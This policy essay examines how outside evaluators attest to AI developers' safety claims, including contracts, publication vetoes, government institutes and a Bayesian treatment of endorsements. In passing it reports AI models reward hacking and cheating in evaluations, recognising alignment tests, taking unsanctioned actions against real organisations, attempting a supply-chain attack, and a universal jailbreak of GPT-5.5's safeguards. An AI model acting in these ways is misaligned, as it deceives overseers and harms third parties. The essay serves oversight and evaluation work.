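> Larkfield claims that the filter on its model Larkfield 3 blocks more than 90% of skilled testers' attempts to get detailed help with making a known biological weapon. It concludes that the risk of misuse is very low. We examined the claim and the conclusion for version 3.1 of the model and version 8 of the filter, as customers used them in October 2026. We did not examine use by Larkfield's own staff or contractors. Larkfield chose the 90% threshold. We counted an attack as successful if two biologists independently judged the model's answer detailed enough to act on. Larkfield gave us complete logs of the test and let us interview four employees. It refused to give us the results of an earlier test from June. We recounted every attack, then repeated 50 picked at random and got the same results. Larkfield reported 200 attacks and two successes. The logs contain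 230 attacks. Larkfield had left out 30 because the filter crashed, and in four of those the model gave detailed help. The correct figure is six successes in 230, or 2.6%. We are highly confident that the filter meets the 90% threshold against attackers like these testers. We do not agree that this makes the risk very low, because a real attacker can keep trying. Our count relies on logs that Larkfield has not published. Larkfield read this statement before publication and removed one sentence about how two attacks worked. The removal does not affect our conclusions. Larkfield had no right to block the statement. Larkfield paid us $200,000, which did not depend on our findings, and gave us free use of its models. Our evidence ends on 30 October 2026, and we signed on 12 November. This statement lapses on 12 May 2027, or earlier if Larkfield changes the model or the filter, or lets any customer's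 traffic bypass the filter.

Tern could publish the short version even after finding everything in the long one, because "broadly agree" leaves room for almost any reservation. The long version gives readers eleven things that they need:

- The exact claim. Larkfield made a claim about blocked attacks and drew a conclusion about risk. Tern accepts the claim and rejects the conclusion, which nobody could guess from "broadly agree".
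- The model version and safeguards. A developer can change a filter overnight, and the filter may not cover everyone. Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic for almost a year, so a line about who falls outside the review can matter a great deal.
- The criteria. "Robust" has no agreed meaning. As Cotra pointed out, developers rarely make standardised claims, so an attester may have to write part of the standard itself. Tern tells readers which part it wrote.
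- The evidence it saw, and what the developer refused. "Extensive access" leaves out whatever Tern requested and did not get. The June results may be irrelevant, or they may be the reason Larkfield ran a second test.
- The work done. An "independent review" could consist of reading Larkfield's report. Recounting the logs is much stronger.
- The conclusion and the confidence behind it. Six successes in 230 attacks are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1% to 6%, so Tern can be confident that the rate is below 10%. If Larkfield had claimed to block 95% of attacks, the same data would have left some doubt.
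- Disagreements. At the corrected rate, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 27 attempts, compared with 69 at the rate Larkfield published.
- Reliance on withheld evidence. Readers learn that they can't repeat the count themselves, and that the sentence Larkfield removed did not contain a reservation.
- Conflicts of interest. These include gifts as well as fees. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and evaluations but accepts access and free model use from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also marks each of its evaluations as a partnership or as having no company involvement.
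- The date. Tern gives one date for the end of its evidence and another for its signature, so readers can see that it checked nothing from November.
- Events that would void the statement. An audit covers a financial year that has finished, but a model stays in use and its circumstances change.

Attesters often forget that last item because the events may be outside the developer's control. In March 2026, Anthropic listed assumptions that had to hold for its sabotage assessment to apply to other models it might soon build. METR wanted Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give a model more opportunity for sabotage there than at Anthropic.

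The choice of grades matters too. In October 2025, when METR found a significant issue in a part of Anthropic's argument, it labeled that part "Non-critical", which sounds like a pass. By March it had changed the label to "Significant issue(s)". METR also graded how far it agreed with each claim. In March it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it only "mostly" agreed about three of the eight routes by which a model might cause a catastrophe, and it was uncertain about one of four supporting claims. It said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

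### Reporting a test

Tern's long statement is still incomplete by the standard in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI wants reports on agentic models, which work through tasks in many steps, to disclose six details, as far as security and confidentiality allow:

1. The claim: whether the test compares models, estimates the most that a model can do, or measures how well safeguards hold.
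2. The content of the test, in enough detail for readers to know which skill or failure it measures.
3. The tested system: the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its safeguards and its "harness", which is OpenAI's word for scaffolding.
4. The budget: the number of attempts, the time, the computing cost and the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), as well as the expected cost of each success where that is relevant.
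5. The elicitation methods: what the testers did to draw out the model's best performance, and how closely their setup matches the broader claim.
6. The validity checks: how the testers looked for anything that could distort the score, and what they did when they found it.

Tern left out how much time and money the testers had. A success rate of 2.6% is far more alarming if each tester had an hour than if each had a month. Six successes in 230 attacks is about one in 38. If each attack cost $30 in time and computing, a success would cost about $1,150 on average, which would not deter anyone seriously trying to make a weapon.

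A small token budget can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI cites a test of hacking ability in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. An attester who had stopped at 10 million could have reported a correct score and still misled readers about what the model could do. OpenAI recommends that testers call such a result a lower bound.

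Validity checks can change a result just as much. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

A check can also make a score less reassuring without changing it. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it recognised the task as a test of its alignment, compared with none in Apollo's comparison samples. Readers need both findings because a model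 that suspects a test may behave differently from one that doesn't.

To OpenAI's credit, much of this advice would make tests of its own models harder to pass. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding tool. That is reasonable if customers use the same tool, but the evaluators should choose the rest of the setup themselves. The playbook doesn't specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is the subject of most of METR's reviews. The confidentiality exception could allow any of the six details to be left out, depending on who decides what is confidential.

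### What developers' contracts allow

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in November 2025. One agreement lets a tester use its work for non-commercial research and publication on two conditions. The tester must not disclose confidential information without written permission, and it must submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit its review to those grounds. As worded, the agreement would let OpenAI refuse approval because it disliked a conclusion.

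The definition of confidential information is also broad. It covers models that OpenAI has not released by the tester's proposed publication date, their outputs, and any work the tester created by using them. If a tester found that a model was too dangerous to release, and OpenAI agreed and shelved it, the tester's most important finding would stay confidential. The same would happen with a model that OpenAI used only internally. Another excerpt, which seems to come from a different form of agreement, ends most confidentiality after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret.

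The terms of the agreement are confidential. Without OpenAI's permission, a tester bound by this clause could not tell readers what OpenAI had stopped it from publishing, or even that OpenAI had the power to stop it. OpenAI therefore helped readers by publishing the excerpts. It calls them illustrative, so some testers may have better terms. It points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after OpenAI reviewed them. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

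The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared eight developers' arrangements for outside testing. It looked at models from 2025, so some of the terms may have changed, and it relied partly on the companies' survey answers.

| Developer | Outside testers' right to publish | Who presents the findings, and other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction | Anthropic gave its own summary of the main findings |
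| OpenAI | For tests before release, after company review and approval; for independent tests of a released model, without approval | OpenAI checks its summary with the tester but has the final say on the system card |
| Google DeepMind | None listed | Company staff rated the severity of what unnamed testers found and wrote the reports |
| xAI | After company review and possible redaction | xAI did not name its testers |
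| Z.ai | Without approval, once the model is public | A research academy under a Chinese ministry tested for "general safety issues" |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No outside testing mentioned | None |

Z.ai had the most generous terms on paper, but a right to publish is useful only if the tester examines something important and then publishes. The freedom to publish after release is also less useful to an attester than to an ordinary tester. Anyone can test a public model, but an attester's conclusions usually depend on confidential records it could see only under the contract.

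Many readers will see only the system card, so the arrangements for it matter. A developer's summary of an outsider's work can report every number correctly and still omit the reservation the outsider cared about most. Asking the outsider to check the summary for factual accuracy does not prevent this. An attester should publish its own statement, and the developer's document should link to it.

### METR's terms with Anthropic

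METR has disclosed its publication terms in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so readers can see how the terms changed over about a year.

| Publication | Anthropic's power over the text | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Publication review under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | The wording of one minor issue |
| May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
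| October 2026 | Redaction of any part and a veto | No redactions; feedback led to minor edits |
| November 2026, review of the risk report | Redaction of any non-public information | Some redactions, with the important ones described |
| November 2026, assessment of AI research | Redaction of any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative |

In October 2025, Anthropic made no changes to METR's review and agreed to link to it. METR thought it was reasonable for Anthropic to review the text before publication, given how sensitive the material was. The two had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would check for leaks, not approve conclusions about safety. METR reported that it had changed neither its conclusions nor its tone as a result. Anthropic honoured the understanding, but an attester should not have to depend on one, because a company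 under pressure might remember it differently.

The March and May reviews disclosed that Anthropic had the stronger power to veto publication of an entire review, because the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR could tell readers if Anthropic redacted anything. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which made a veto riskier because people would have noticed that the review never appeared. METR said it wanted to limit publication review to redactions in future.

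The one change in March was small. METR reworded a minor issue to reveal less about how Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. Readers can't see a change of wording as they can a blacked-out passage. They know about this one only because METR counted it as a redaction and reported it, and other attesters should do the same.

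Jurkovic and colleagues worked under similar terms in October 2026. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic's feedback, they made minor changes to wording, clarity and some of their methodology, and kept all their conclusions. An unused veto can still affect what an attester writes, particularly if the attester hopes the developer will invite it back. Outsiders cannot measure that effect, and the attester may not notice it.

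By then Anthropic had announced new terms for the METR team working in its offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team could publish its conclusions without a veto. EconoTimes noted that Anthropic could still require it to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's two publications of November 2026 fit this description. In both, METR discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and does not mention a veto.

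The heaviest redactions so far, in METR's assessment of AI research, therefore came after the veto had apparently ended, partly because METR had seen much more. An attester that studies a company's computing records and unreleased models can hardly describe its best evidence without revealing secrets, whereas one that reads only a report has few to reveal. A right to redact "any non-public information" is also very broad, since almost everything an attester learns from a developer is non-public. A narrower right would require the developer to show what harm each passage could do, and to whom.

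The new terms did protect conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, including METR's view that the company's models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. White later told Parliament that Anthropic broadly agreed with the assessment of its research. For an attester, the right to publish an unwelcome conclusion matters more than the right to publish every piece of evidence. The attester also needs the right to disclose that the developer removed something and whether the conclusion depends on it. Otherwise, readers could mistake a heavily redacted statement for a complete one.

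### Revision before publication

A developer can also change an attestation legitimately, by fixing the problems the attester found. The list of issues in METR's October 2025 review shrank before publication from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant. METR explained that some of the published issues were new, so more than 11 of the original ones must have been removed. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points by revising its own report, and others in conversation or in writing.

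The revisions changed more than wording, as Anthropic's correction about pressure on the model's reasoning shows. If METR had withheld its objections until publication day, readers would have had a weaker report and a longer list of complaints about it, some of them misunderstandings that a short conversation could have cleared up.

METR's published review does not list the issues that Anthropic resolved before the final version. Readers can't tell what half of the original significant issues were, or whether Anthropic resolved them with new evidence or by softening a sentence. Anthropic makes many safety decisions without METR's review, and the flaws in a first draft are a fair indication of how well it reasons in those cases. Readers lose that evidence too. If a developer expects the public to see only the final version, it can also submit a careless draft and let the attester find the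 mistakes.

Financial audits have the same gap. If Calder Instruments corrects its accounts before publishing them, shareholders see a clean opinion and may never learn that the auditor found a missing bill. They lose less than readers of an AI attestation, because accounting rules define what the corrected figures mean. Readers of a safety argument also need to judge its reasoning.

METR tried a remedy in March 2026 by publishing reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It had received the original on 11 February and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned the revised report on 3 March. In its review of the revised report, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that Anthropic had already partly resolved in private.

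METR also listed every removed issue in an appendix, usually beside the sentence from Anthropic's report that had prompted it, so readers can judge how serious the first version's flaws were. Two of the issues were significant. Anthropic had based a central argument on the idea that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but METR thought they could plausibly arise in other stages too. Anthropic had also not stated clearly enough, in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. One of the minor issues was a claim about poisoned training data for which Anthropic had given no reasoning.

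Both reviews concluded overall that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) nevertheless advised readers to use the review of the February version, because that review assessed the report as METR had originally received it, and promised another update if the final public text changed enough to affect its opinions. METR (2026) did the same in May for the section on automated research. Both times, it put the summary of the original review on its web page and offered the updated review as a separate document.

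Publishing both versions means readers have to work out which review applies to the text they are reading, and the attester has to maintain two documents that differ in a few places. Publishing both is easiest to justify when the developer's report is already public, as it was in March and May, because people may have relied on the original for weeks and deserve to know what was wrong with it.

The October 2025 review began with unpublished drafts, and the case for making those public is weaker. If every early mistake became public, a developer might share its drafts later or only once they were more polished, leaving the attester less chance to influence unfinished tests. But an attester could still publish a list of the issues it dropped and why, without confidential details. The list in METR's March review takes up about three pages.

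## What government institutes and legal duties add

A private attester has to negotiate with the developer for access and the right to publish. Governments can strengthen outsiders' position by running their own institutes, which may know things that private groups don't, and by requiring developers to accept an outside examination. By late 2026 the British and American institutes had tested many models, but most of the rules on who must obtain an outside opinion were new or full of exceptions.

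### What an institute can bring

Whether a safeguard is strong enough depends partly on who is likely to attack it and what they still lack. Intelligence agencies may have secret evidence on both. OpenAI says that CAISI, the US institute, worked with other parts of the US government when it tested the company's GPT-5.5 for biological risks before release, and used hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. AISI, the British institute, works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A private biosecurity group could hire excellent scientists and still lack access to secret evidence about attackers. But the public can't see that evidence either, so if an attestation relies on it, readers have to trust evidence withheld by the state as well as by the developer.

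Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither loses a client by reporting a bad result. METR doesn't charge for its risk assessments either, but it has to raise money elsewhere.

Elected politicians can also question a government institute about its work. During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident, then an account of its security changes and an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. METR, which is not a government body, has also disclosed its own security near-misses. But if AISI had published nothing, Parliament could have called a minister to explain.

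### Three statements by the institutes

AISI published the first of these itself, in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours.

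AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. This may understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, but AISI cautioned that this offered little reassurance because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network.

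This is a careful report of a test, but it is not an attestation. AISI gave no opinion on Anthropic's safeguards, its reasoning or its plans for the model. It published average scores but not the records of the attempts, so readers can't check how the model succeeded. Those records matter more since July, when AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 later completed the same kind of simulation once in ten attempts, but so few attempts can't show that it was the weaker model.

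The statement also applies only to the version that AISI tested. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a saved version of the model) and published further results.

AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards comes closer to an attestation, because OpenAI was claiming that those safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting around a model's safeguards that works for many different requests. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

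OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI had established that an earlier version failed, but it could not verify whether OpenAI had fixed the fault in the final version, because the copy it received had a configuration problem.

OpenAI also says that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate outside tests. It doesn't say that these included AISI's method, though a hurried reader could easily assume so. OpenAI's internal safety advisers found that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, but an auditor with this gap in its evidence could not give a clean opinion.

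OpenAI was right to withhold the attack method, but it could safely have published the number of requests in the test, what the configuration problem was and the date of any retest. Repeating a known attack is usually much quicker than inventing one, so testers with a working copy of the final version might have found out within days whether the attack still worked, even after the launch.

OpenAI's system card also includes CAISI's finding on biology, which is much shorter. CAISI tested the version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI planned to release and another that refused fewer requests. Its testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in biological abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing.

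Each part of that sentence limits what CAISI is vouching for. "Did not indicate" resembles the wording of limited assurance. "Broad" leaves room for a large increase in one narrow skill. The comparison with GPT-5 doesn't show how dangerous GPT-5 was, and OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology. OpenAI doesn't give the scores, the number of experts or a description of the scenarios. There may be good reasons to keep some of that secret, but without it an outside biologist can do little with the result. OpenAI reports no test of its safeguards by CAISI, so the question of whether CAISI checked a later fix didn't arise.

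### Voluntary access and political direction

Neither institute can normally require a developer to hand over an unreleased model. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that a software trade group welcomed CAISI's role in bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The voluntary approach has produced a lot of testing, but the institutes and METR both risk losing access to a developer's next model if they embarrass that developer.

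Governments can change their institutes' priorities. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said the government had renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan. Both institutes also had "Safety" in their names until their governments renamed them in 2025.

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how politics can affect the use of a sound measurement. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security, and the commerce secretary used the announcement to warn against relying on foreign AI. The figures may well have been right, but a government has an obvious interest in publicising the faults of a rival country's models and might be less forthcoming about faults in its own companies' models.

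None of the three statements says that a model is safe. Testers can prove that a safeguard fails by breaking it, but if they can't break it, someone with more time still might. An institute also has little to gain from endorsing a product, since the government would share the blame if something went wrong. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves the public unsure whether the developer's claim is right. An institute could settle that without declaring anything safe. For example, if AISI had been able to test OpenAI's final safeguards, it could have said whether they stopped the attack it had found.

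### Who must obtain an outside opinion

The main rules in force in December 2026 differ in what they require of the third party and in how easily a developer can avoid them.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code for complying with the EU AI Act | State law | Company policy |
| Outside examination | Required for each systemic risk, with exceptions | Not required | Required only in certain cases |
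| Outsider's task | Test the model | The developer decides | Review the developer's argument and redactions |
| Main reader | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders test its most advanced models for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. The developer may skip this testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip the testing if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

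The developer sends the AI Office any available reports from its evaluators, or explains why it used none. The public may get only a summary. Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic, this arrangement lets an official body examine the basis for the published conclusion. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models by demanding documents, appointing experts to evaluate a model and imposing fines. But under the Code, outsiders are asked to test models, not to judge whether the developer's safety argument is sound. Meta declined to sign the Code and has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

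California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its fullest disclosure duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, though it could comply by stating that none did.

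SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A later investigator would therefore have that information to examine, much as audit inspectors have auditors' working papers.

California is still working out how to apply the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Stricter rules may follow. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits.

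### Anthropic's rule for its own reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats outside review as a substitute for publication. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Redactions are significant if they prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions. Anthropic could therefore publish an unredacted report on a highly capable model without any outside review. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

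The first condition has a serious weakness because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic decided that the models in its August 2026 report had not, so the report did not trigger a compulsory review, regardless of how much Anthropic redacted. METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. A company that wrongly concludes that its models are below the threshold can therefore avoid the review most likely to reveal the mistake.

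In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a partial remedy by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The trust, the board, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can each declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object if the public version hides too much.

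The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. The reviewer has to assess the report's information and reasoning, state any disagreements and apply the four tests for redactions that METR has used. It may not publish confidential information but may otherwise write what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic treated it. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work from AI companies.

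Two gaps remain in Anthropic's external review. First, the chief executive and the policy officer approve a risk report before Anthropic has to send it to a reviewer, who then has 30 days to comment, so the reviewer may be judging a decision that Anthropic has already made. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews earlier, before the board and trust consider the report. Second, Anthropic promises the reviewer the report and some time for questions, but not the logs and test results behind the report. A review limited to the report and questions could fall below even the lowest AI Assurance Level.

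About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy whenever its board agrees, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

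### Proposals for compulsory examination

Three proposals in the US Congress would make examination less dependent on a developer's consent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December.

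An evaluator with a legal right of access to a company could not lose that access for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. But the public would benefit only indirectly unless the evaluator could also publish its conclusions. A regulator might read everything and decide that a model was acceptable, yet leave outsiders no better able to judge the developer's claims.

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed similar duties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, among five principles for legislation. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators by choice. A law would also bind its competitors and stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient.

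An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, shows why the rest of such a law matters. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, the third of the proposals in Congress. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. The three proposals now in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

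### Box-ticking and the advantage of size

Critics of compulsory audits expect developers to buy the cheapest opinion that satisfies the law, and evaluators to work through a fixed list of tests. Such a list could go out of date quickly. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. In AISI's tests two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. A law that had prescribed those tasks would soon have required a test that every leading model passed.

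Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying the questions an evaluator must answer and the access it gets, while letting it choose the tests. Anthropic's policy takes roughly this approach to external reviews. Some routine checks would also be useful. An auditor with a standard checklist might have found the contractors' unfiltered access at Anthropic by asking for a list of all traffic that bypassed the filters. For a developer that now invites no outside reviewers, even a routine examination would be an improvement.

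The other common objection is that large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. How much this matters depends on where the law sets its threshold. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic audit at up to about $600,000, which is 0.12% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. A deeper audit at $5 million a year would cost 1% of revenue, which is a burden but would hardly keep such a company out of the market. Congress made a similar allowance in finance in 2010, when it exempted the smallest listed companies from having an auditor report on their internal controls.

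A size threshold doesn't stop large companies from influencing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Their suspicion is a good reason to keep developers from choosing their own examiners or writing the standard they must meet, but a weaker reason to oppose compulsory examination, because developers already do both under a voluntary system.

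## How far a statement should change a reader's mind

An endorsement is more informative the more likely the attester would have been to refuse it if the claim were unsound. Readers can't judge that likelihood from a single statement, and a developer that chooses its own attester can pick one that rarely objects.

### One endorsement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an endorsement is worth. Start with the odds that the claim is sound. Then multiply them by the number of times likelier an endorsement is for a sound claim than for an unsound one. With S for a sound claim, U for an unsound one and E for an endorsement, the rule is:

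P(S | E) / P(U | E) = [P(S) / P(U)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | U)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | U) is the probability of an endorsement given that the claim is unsound.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose filter Tern examined, claims that its next model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. A reader is 80% confident that the claim is sound, or odds of 4 to 1. Larkfield hires a lenient attester that endorses 95% of sound claims and 40% of unsound ones. The attester is therefore 0.95 / 0.40, or 2.375, times as likely to endorse the claim if it is sound as if it is unsound. An endorsement raises the reader's odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90% confidence.

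If 800 of 1,000 such claims are sound, the lenient attester endorses 760 of the sound claims and 80 of the 200 unsound ones, so about 90% of its endorsements are right. A strict attester that endorses 10% of unsound claims would approve the same 760 sound claims but only 20 unsound ones. Its endorsement would raise the reader's confidence to about 97%, even if both attesters published the same sentence. A more suspicious reader who started at 50% confidence would reach about 70% after the lenient attester's endorsement and 90% after the strict attester's.

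No attester can state exactly how often it approves unsound claims, because people seldom find out later which claims were unsound. Readers have to estimate the rate from the attester's access, methods and record. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026, and accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion each time. That record would look the same whether Anthropic was right every time or METR agreed too easily. METR's detailed objections are better evidence of strictness, since an attester that notices a miscounted survey answer would probably notice a larger problem.

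An attester can also be so cautious that its refusals are only weak evidence against a claim. If it endorsed half of sound claims and 5% of unsound ones, its endorsement would be slightly more informative than the strict attester's. But its refusal would lower the reader's confidence only from 80% to 68%, whereas the strict attester's would lower it to 18%. A government institute that avoids endorsing any product is close to this case.

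### Shopping for an attester

Now suppose Larkfield can quietly try three lenient attesters and show the public one endorsement. All three would refuse an unsound claim with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so an unsound claim gets at least one endorsement about 78% of the time. Because a sound claim also almost always gets one, the endorsement should raise the reader's confidence only from 80% to about 84%. If the reader knew that two of the three had refused, that confidence should fall to about 6%.

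These figures assume that, among unsound claims, one attester's refusal doesn't change the probability that another will refuse, and that the same holds among sound claims. If all three attesters always made the same decision, Larkfield would gain nothing by asking more than one, and a reader who saw an endorsement could again be 90% confident that the claim was sound.

Shopping for attesters can mislead readers even when every attester is honest. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes a model of credit ratings in which each agency's estimates are unbiased, but the published ratings are too favourable because sellers choose which ones to reveal.

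Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have given borrowers several ways to do this. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, describe how a borrower that disliked its proposed rating could pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the rating might never appear. Agencies also sold advance assessments, so a borrower could learn its likely rating before deciding whether to request one. An AI developer could similarly show some of its evidence to several evaluators in informal meetings, then hire the one that seemed easiest to satisfy.

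In Farhi and colleagues' model, many sellers apply to a demanding certifier first and go to an easier one if rejected, as academics do with journals. Certifiers keep rejections secret because sellers prefer it. If the demanding certifiers agreed among themselves to reveal applications, they would only become less attractive to sellers. A legal requirement to reveal applications can help sellers, because a certificate from an easier certifier then no longer suggests a hidden rejection. The effect on buyers is mixed in the model, but Farhi and colleagues say the case for the requirement is stronger if buyers are naive.

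They also find that sellers are more likely to try the demanding certifier first when they are patient and a rejection is unlikely to leak. AI developers are usually in a hurry to release their models, which should discourage them from trying attesters one after another, but they could still approach several at once.

*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that new corporate bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies biased in the issuing company's favour, especially when a bond has only one rating. Companies also often delay less favourable ratings until after they have sold the bond. Both effects are strongest for complex bonds that are hard to rate. AI safety claims are also hard to judge, and often only one attester examines them. Bond investors do allow for the bias, but they can learn from a long history of downgrades and defaults.

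### When no endorsement appears

Suppose readers know that Larkfield commissioned a review from one lenient attester, and the expected date passes without an endorsement. If Larkfield would have published any endorsement it received, readers can infer that the attester refused. Out of the 1,000 claims, the attester refuses to endorse 40 sound ones and 120 unsound ones. Only 40 of those 160 claims are sound, so the reader's confidence should fall from 80% to 25%.

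A missing endorsement lowers a reader's confidence much less if the reader doesn't know whether there was a review. Larkfield could then hide a refusal among the claims that nobody reviewed. Suppose developers commission reviews for half of all claims, whether or not the claims are sound. The claims without an endorsement then include 420 sound ones and 160 unsound ones, and the reader's confidence falls only to about 72%.

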